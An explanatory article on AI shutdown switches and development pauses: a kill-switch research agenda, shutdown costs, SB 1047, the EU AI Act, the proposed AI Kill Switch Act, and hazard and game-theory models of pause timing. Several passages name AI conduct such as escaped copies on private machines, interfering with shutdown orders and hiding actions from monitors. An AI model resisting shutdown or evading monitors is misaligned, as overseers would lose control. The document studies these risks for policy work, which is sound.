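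This is a research agenda, not yet a design. Its roughly 400 questions include which agency should control an American switch and how many false alarms are acceptable. One of the most pressing is how far AI can spread before a switch becomes infeasible. Barnett and Scher suggest possible tests for when a model should not spread, such as whether it makes AI research five times as fast or reaches "Critical" on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's test results for Astra suggest that the world may already be near one of these limits.

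Such a switch would reach training runs and data centres that no single company could stop. It would be much less useful against copies already hidden on thousands of private machines, and the agenda leaves open how the world could shut down an AI that had escaped. Its possible answers include having compute providers check customers' identities, as banks do, to make it harder for an AI to rent compute.

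### The cost of using it

The more people rely on an AI system, the more harm they do by switching it off. Papernot warns that cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch as businesses and institutions automate more of their work, because the cutoff would also stop all their legitimate uses of it. He calls the likely costs "enormous".

Suppose that leaving a dangerous system on would do 100 units of damage, and shutting it down would do 2. Shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 2 per cent. Once hospitals, firms and government offices depend on the system, shutting it down might do 30 units of damage, and the threshold rises to 30 per cent. An alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being genuine would justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second. So even an AI that doesn't resist shutdown can become hard to switch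 off because many people need it. Backup systems reduce the harm from a shutdown, but users have to maintain them and practise with them before an emergency.

A shutdown also loses the company money and weakens its competitive position. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, "the incentives are just not aligned" to use one.

Several experts dislike the image of a single switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls it reductive because so many technologies depend on each other. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers a range of actions that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thinks a kill switch is hopeless if a company hasn't decided in advance how it will respond. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University worries that the debate encourages people to imagine an AI with a will of its own, when the more concrete risk is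 growing dependence on such systems.

Critics who say there is no single off switch are right about AI as a whole, and there probably never will be one. Their criticism applies much less to one company's newest model while its weights are secret and it runs in a few known buildings. At the start of a takeoff, that model is probably the system people would most need to stop. Dependence can also contribute to loss of control, because people who depend on a system will take longer to act when it misbehaves.

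### What the law requires

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping training and shutting down the model and its derivatives, but only those the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rule covers particular uses of AI, so the button might stop a hospital's diagnostic tool while the model behind it kept running for everyone else.

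The most direct American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

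The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the weights, which investigators need, so a shutdown under the bill would be reversible and would leave a file that someone could steal.

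In writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and steps milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. The milder steps are a sensible response to the problem of dependence, because an official whose only options are to do nothing or stop everything will probably wait too long.

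The bill has a large gap for takeoff scenarios, because the self-improvement loop runs mainly on models a company hasn't released yet, while the bill covers companies for the systems they offer to others. Its list of required abilities doesn't mention stopping a training run, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack on Hugging Face began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The department might argue that an attack on a real company falls outside the exception, since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

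The reporting deadline and the fines are further weaknesses. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, enough time for five doublings if capability doubles every three days. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies, but less than the daily revenue of one earning more than $7.3 billion a year. The government could also go to court for further remedies.

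As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would reach much further. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new federal department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or disable them. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, whether or not a company has released them. Companies could not train or modify such systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Both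 versions went to committee, and the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models.

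## When does pausing a takeoff lower the risk?

A pause stops capability from rising, but people still live with the AI they already have. Whether the pause lowers the risk depends on how dangerous that AI is and on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this for a takeoff that begins with an AI able to do all software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, which takes 18 months at full speed.

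Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer that uses 45 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 50 per cent for research on capability and 5 per cent for research on safety. Compute doubles every six months and better models speed up the research, so the developer crosses the second half of the capability scale in only about three months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, about aligning, understanding and testing models. What researchers learn from one model also makes later models safer.

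### Two kinds of hazard

The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard, λ, is the rate per month at which it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of keeping a model of capability F in use for a month. In the second term, k(F) is the danger, per unit of capability gained, of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress, dF/dt, gives a danger per month. Following Bostrom, Gan calls the first term the state hazard and the second the step hazard. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them.

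A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 over a year, so the probability of a catastrophe in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12) = 0.113, or about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly below 12 per cent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

At full speed, the scenario has a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. This probability is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also cites others who put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

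### An early pause and a late one

During a pause, the step hazard is zero, but the state hazard continues. Safety knowledge can grow, and the developer accumulates chips that it isn't using for capability research.

To isolate the effect of the chips, Gan supposes that safety research produces no knowledge. A 12-month pause at the start then adds only 12 × 0.00235 = 0.0282 of hazard, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and reduces the later hazard by 0.201. This reduction comes entirely from the extra compute. The developer has four times as much as it began with, so it gets through the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18 and exposes people to each of the more dangerous models for less time. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent.

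A later pause avoids about as much hazard as an earlier one, but it exposes people to a more dangerous model while it lasts. A pause that starts after 12.8 months adds as much hazard as it avoids, and any later pause raises the risk. At the end, waiting adds hazard at about 0.6 a month, roughly 250 times the rate at the start.

If safety research works, a pause has a second benefit, because new knowledge reduces the hazard still ahead. At the start, when the remaining hazard is 1.386, each month of pause lowers it by about 0.12. Near the end, the benefit is small because little hazard remains. The table gives the date after which even a short pause raises the risk, leaving out the effect of stored compute.

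| What the compute does during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Pausing raises the risk after |
|---|---|---|
| It all serves customers | Half the usual | Month 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | Usual | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share goes to safety | 2.16 times the usual | Month 16.7 |

Delaying a pause can still be better than pausing at once if safety researchers learn more from stronger models. Suppose their work becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, and half of what they learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a year-long pause is then month 9.2. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent from pausing at once.

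The size of the benefit from a pause is largely an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause with the usual safety share would cut the probability from 75 to 40 per cent, because the AI Futures Project had judged that capping each company's risk would cut it that far. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The result on timing is more reliable, because it depends mainly on later models being more dangerous than earlier ones. If the starting probability were only 25 per cent, the year's pause without any learning would lower it to about 22 per cent, and month 12.8 would still be the dividing line.

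A pause can also be too short. The AI Futures Project suggests capping each company's risk at, for example, 1 per cent a month. To stay under a similar cap, the developer in Gan's scenario must learn enough to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if all compute goes to safety research. OpenAI's pause in 2026 lasted only a few weeks. If a rival would overtake the developer after a year's delay, the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months. If safety research is also only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk cap and the 30-month limit.

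### Would stored-up compute make the restart more dangerous?

Stored compute makes an early pause worthwhile in this example, but it is also a common reason for opposing one. Gan notes that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists such a "compute overhang" among the ways a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project also warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

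The disagreement is about how the danger of training a new model depends on speed. Gan assumes that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard for half as long, so the total step hazard stays the same, while finishing sooner reduces the state hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they accept that merely bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged. They add that faster growth raises the risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

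Gan doesn't calculate that alternative, but it can be worked out from the same figures. After the 12-month pause, research restarts at twice its original speed and is still about 35 per cent faster at the end. If the step hazard per month rose with the square of the speed, and nothing else changed, the faster restart would add about 0.29 of hazard. That is more than the 0.201 it saves, so the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 per cent.

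The steeper relationship seems more realistic, because some safety work, such as tracing an incident to its cause, takes a fixed amount of time. A developer moving twice as fast gets twice as far before that work is done.

Developers could avoid the problem by restarting slowly. With four times the compute, Gan's developer can follow its original path using 12.5 per cent of its compute for capability research instead of 50, and put the rest into safety. If it has also spent the whole pause on safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 per cent at the assumed productivity, though customers get nothing for 30 months. Somebody would have to enforce the lower share, because the developer would have strong commercial reasons to exceed it, and inspectors can't easily tell safety research from capability research.

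Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue against stopping for good, because halting growth isn't safe if any dangerous technology already exists. Growth can lower the risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

### Bostrom's short, late pause

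Bostrom counts a cost of waiting that isn't part of Gan's hazard. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once then lengthens the average life if

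(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Waiting is still worthwhile if safety research lowers x fast enough, but in most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is under ten years. For many of them, he recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This pause comes later than the best pause in most of Gan's cases. One reason is that the developer in Gan's cases keeps its current model in use during the pause. If people could contain a model and paused before putting it into wide use, they would be much less exposed to it.

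The 97 per cent figure also depends on counting only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and acknowledges that existential risk becomes a central concern once they are included. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Pausing next to a rival

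A developer that pauses alone may achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the model to three competing companies. Each gains by finishing first but bears only part of the danger it adds, so they complete the takeoff in just 18 months. A common limit on research compute, set in their joint interest, would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. If only one company slows to that pace, the others slow only part of the way.

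*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country whose rival is six months behind. At first, about four fifths of the rival's progress comes from adopting the leader's discoveries. If the leader pauses, the rival gradually runs out of discoveries to adopt, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. In this scenario, using all 12 months for safety research lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent.

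If two countries pause together, they can pause for longer, and the probability falls to 7 per cent after 24 months. But this assumes that the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the rival also completes its takeoff, the probability is 79 per cent.

### Why an agreement runs out of time

Both countries keep accumulating chips during a joint pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a rival that secretly resumed work could catch the halted leader. Catching up would take 12 months if the rival resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.74 months after two. The capability gap is the same in each case, but after two years the leader has less than half as long to discover the breach and respond.

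Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other waits, it gets 3.2 and the waiting country gets 0.6. If the waiting country finds out in time, it restarts, and both race and get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32 per cent, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

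As the time for discovery shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 per cent. In the example, this costs each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 after two years. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a higher cost. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which a voluntary agreement no longer holds.

| Conditions | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
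| The basic example | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

If monitoring costs half as much, the same 1.5 pays for twice as much of it, so inspectors can manage with half the warning time and the agreement lasts nearly to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheat could no longer catch up before the planned restart. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer too, because faster compute growth ends the agreement sooner, at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

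These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations. The game also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss, although in the example a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still finish its takeoff first. A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that tried anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

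### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how two rivals might carry out such a pause. The group calls it Plan A because it is what they recommend, not what they predict. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported its release on 9 July, lists the plan's main aims as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Gan's summary of the terms, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* likens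 the plan to an arms control deal and suggests that this openness would let people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* proposes using the pause to solve alignment. Developers would first use independently trained AI systems to monitor one another, then build expert-level AI that is honest and cooperative. Vast numbers of these expert-level systems would do alignment research to try to design AI that people can understand much better or even prove safe. If this research doesn't succeed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

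Gan's takeoff model ends at the level where Plan A pauses, so it can't be used to evaluate the plan directly, but it does show two ways the plan could fail. First, holding AI at a high level exposes people to a dangerous system for years, which is worthwhile only if that system makes safety research much more productive or the slower approach has already made it fairly safe. Second, the pause would last five years, more than three times as long as the voluntary agreement in the basic example.

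Critics have attacked Plan A from both sides. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. This objection doesn't address the plan's main argument, which requires only a substantial risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement that would halt dangerous advances now, before AI reaches expert level. In Gan's model, one advantage of an early halt is that people live with a less dangerous system while they wait. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. *A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a permanent halt because the agreement might collapse or covert projects might get ahead.

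One reader commenting on the announcement objects that the plan assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence, an idea most politicians would find absurd. The reader adds that a government that did believe this would probably take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

The people who proposed the plan give it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if it does, according to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.
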